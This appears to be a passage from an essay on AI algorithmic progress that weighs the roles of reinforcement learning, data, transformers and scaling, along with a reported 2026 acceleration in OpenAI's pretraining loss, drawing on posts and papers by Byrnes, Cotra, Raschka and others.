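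Much of the ability came from the earlier training. When DeepSeek applied similar reinforcement learning to a smaller model, that model reached only 47 percent on the contest. Training the smaller model on solutions written by R1 brought it to nearly 73 percent. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models without reinforcement learning could solve at least as many problems as models with it when given hundreds of attempts at each. At least in the models they tested, reinforcement learning mostly made the models find good solutions more reliably. That is valuable, but it works only on a model that already produces good solutions some of the time.

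Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on its index of AI capabilities sped up in 2024, and links the timing to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed that year, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suspects that both companies got the same boost from reinforcement learning at different times. If so, a simple idea roughly doubled the speed of progress at each company, but it took more than a year to have this effect at both.

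### Is the rest just tuning?

Byrnes has used this history to argue that a new kind of AI could mature very quickly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, other than the transformer, have raised efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018. He counts better data, longer inputs, hardware-specific engineering and reinforcement learning separately.

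He thinks Ho's trend is largely a product of the method. If researchers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger, the method would still have shown algorithmic progress every year, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever-larger models improves by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't improve at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

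As a rough check, Byrnes compares OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with Karpathy's nanochat, which cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. He suggests that this 600-fold fall in cost could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses he chose to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

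One reader replied that Gundlach's team had tested six innovations while the field had produced more than 40. The reader listed many that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer had used, and credited one new training method, Muon, with saving about a factor of two. A member of Gundlach's team answered that the study deliberately stopped in 2023. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5 to about 10 in response to the comments.

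Another reader objected to leaving out reinforcement learning, because it lets a small model match a larger one trained without it. Estimates that include it can be far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the computation needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post attributes most of this decline to a few models, such as Grok 3, that used unusually large amounts of computation for their ability. The commenter expects that excluding these models would give a figure close to earlier estimates.

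Byrnes concludes that researchers soon get near the limit of what an approach can do with the available data and hardware, so a new approach might need little further work once somebody finds it. He admits that the comparison isn't strong evidence. It also leaves out the years of growth in computation and data that made the transformer so powerful. Byrnes expects the next approach to need little of either, but nothing in the history of language models suggests that it will.

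Data may have mattered more than the learning algorithm even for small models. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using public methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. Better data might help big models less, because they have more room for poor-quality text. Patel and Han also argue that better methods were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. A comparison at 10^19 operations would miss most of that value.

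Small improvements can still add up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, an average of 4.4 percent each. The research organisation METR estimated that each 1 percent speedup took around 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold speedup took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

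### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released a record of how well its models since GPT-3.5 had predicted a fixed sample of the company's code. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the measure is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the correct token a 50 percent chance would score 0.69.

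In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. The typical probability given to the correct token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent. With the same methods, steady growth in computation should reduce loss by less each year, so it can't explain the acceleration.

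The acceleration needn't have come from one discovery. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its initial training and then fixed the problem. The models would then have benefited almost at once from two years of ordinary research and from computing power that had gone unused for this purpose. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation, which OpenAI hasn't provided. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the acceleration is algorithmic progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also mentions concerns that the curve may have been distorted by the small sample or by a change in how the models split text into tokens.

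The loss record also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, but it predicted the code hardly any better. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among publicly downloadable reasoning models, those with the same loss still improve 52 percent as fast as the best ones. So about half of these models' recent progress may have come from outside the initial training.

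### Did any change resemble the step from ape to human?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most modern AI techniques only harness the intelligence produced by a much simpler process, training a system to predict a very large amount of data. This account suits the genetic-difference argument, and the process is easy to describe. But the description doesn't include the data itself, and a transformer trained on random characters would learn nothing useful.

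Reinforcement learning for reasoning comes closest to being a small algorithmic change that produced a large jump. It could require little extra computation, and models went from failing most problems in a hard contest to solving most of them. But the gains were largest where a program could check the answer, and the underlying models had already learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If the comparison with evolution holds at all, this change looks more like learning to use inherited abilities well than like evolving a new kind of brain.

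The transformer was a more general improvement, but it didn't produce human-level ability when it appeared. By outside estimates, OpenAI used around 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, about a million times as many as Google used for its best translation model in 2017. Developers also collected far more text in those years, and the transformer mattered because it made these increases worthwhile.

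A future edit might not need years of scaling before it produced a large improvement. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies now have the computers. If someone found a method with a better exponent today, they could try it within months at a scale near the bottom row of the table above. The resulting jump could be much larger than the transformer's in 2017, even if the edit were no bigger or cleverer. The post also argues that new approaches have mostly allowed scaling to continue after an old approach stopped benefiting from it. If the next one does the same, progress would continue at about its previous rate.

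The transformer gives some idea of how large a jump one algorithmic change has produced so far. Gundlach estimates that, at 2017 levels of computation, its advantage was equivalent to a 77-fold increase in computation. Earlier estimates range from 20-fold to 60-fold. Computation in notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so even the highest estimate equals roughly three years of that growth.
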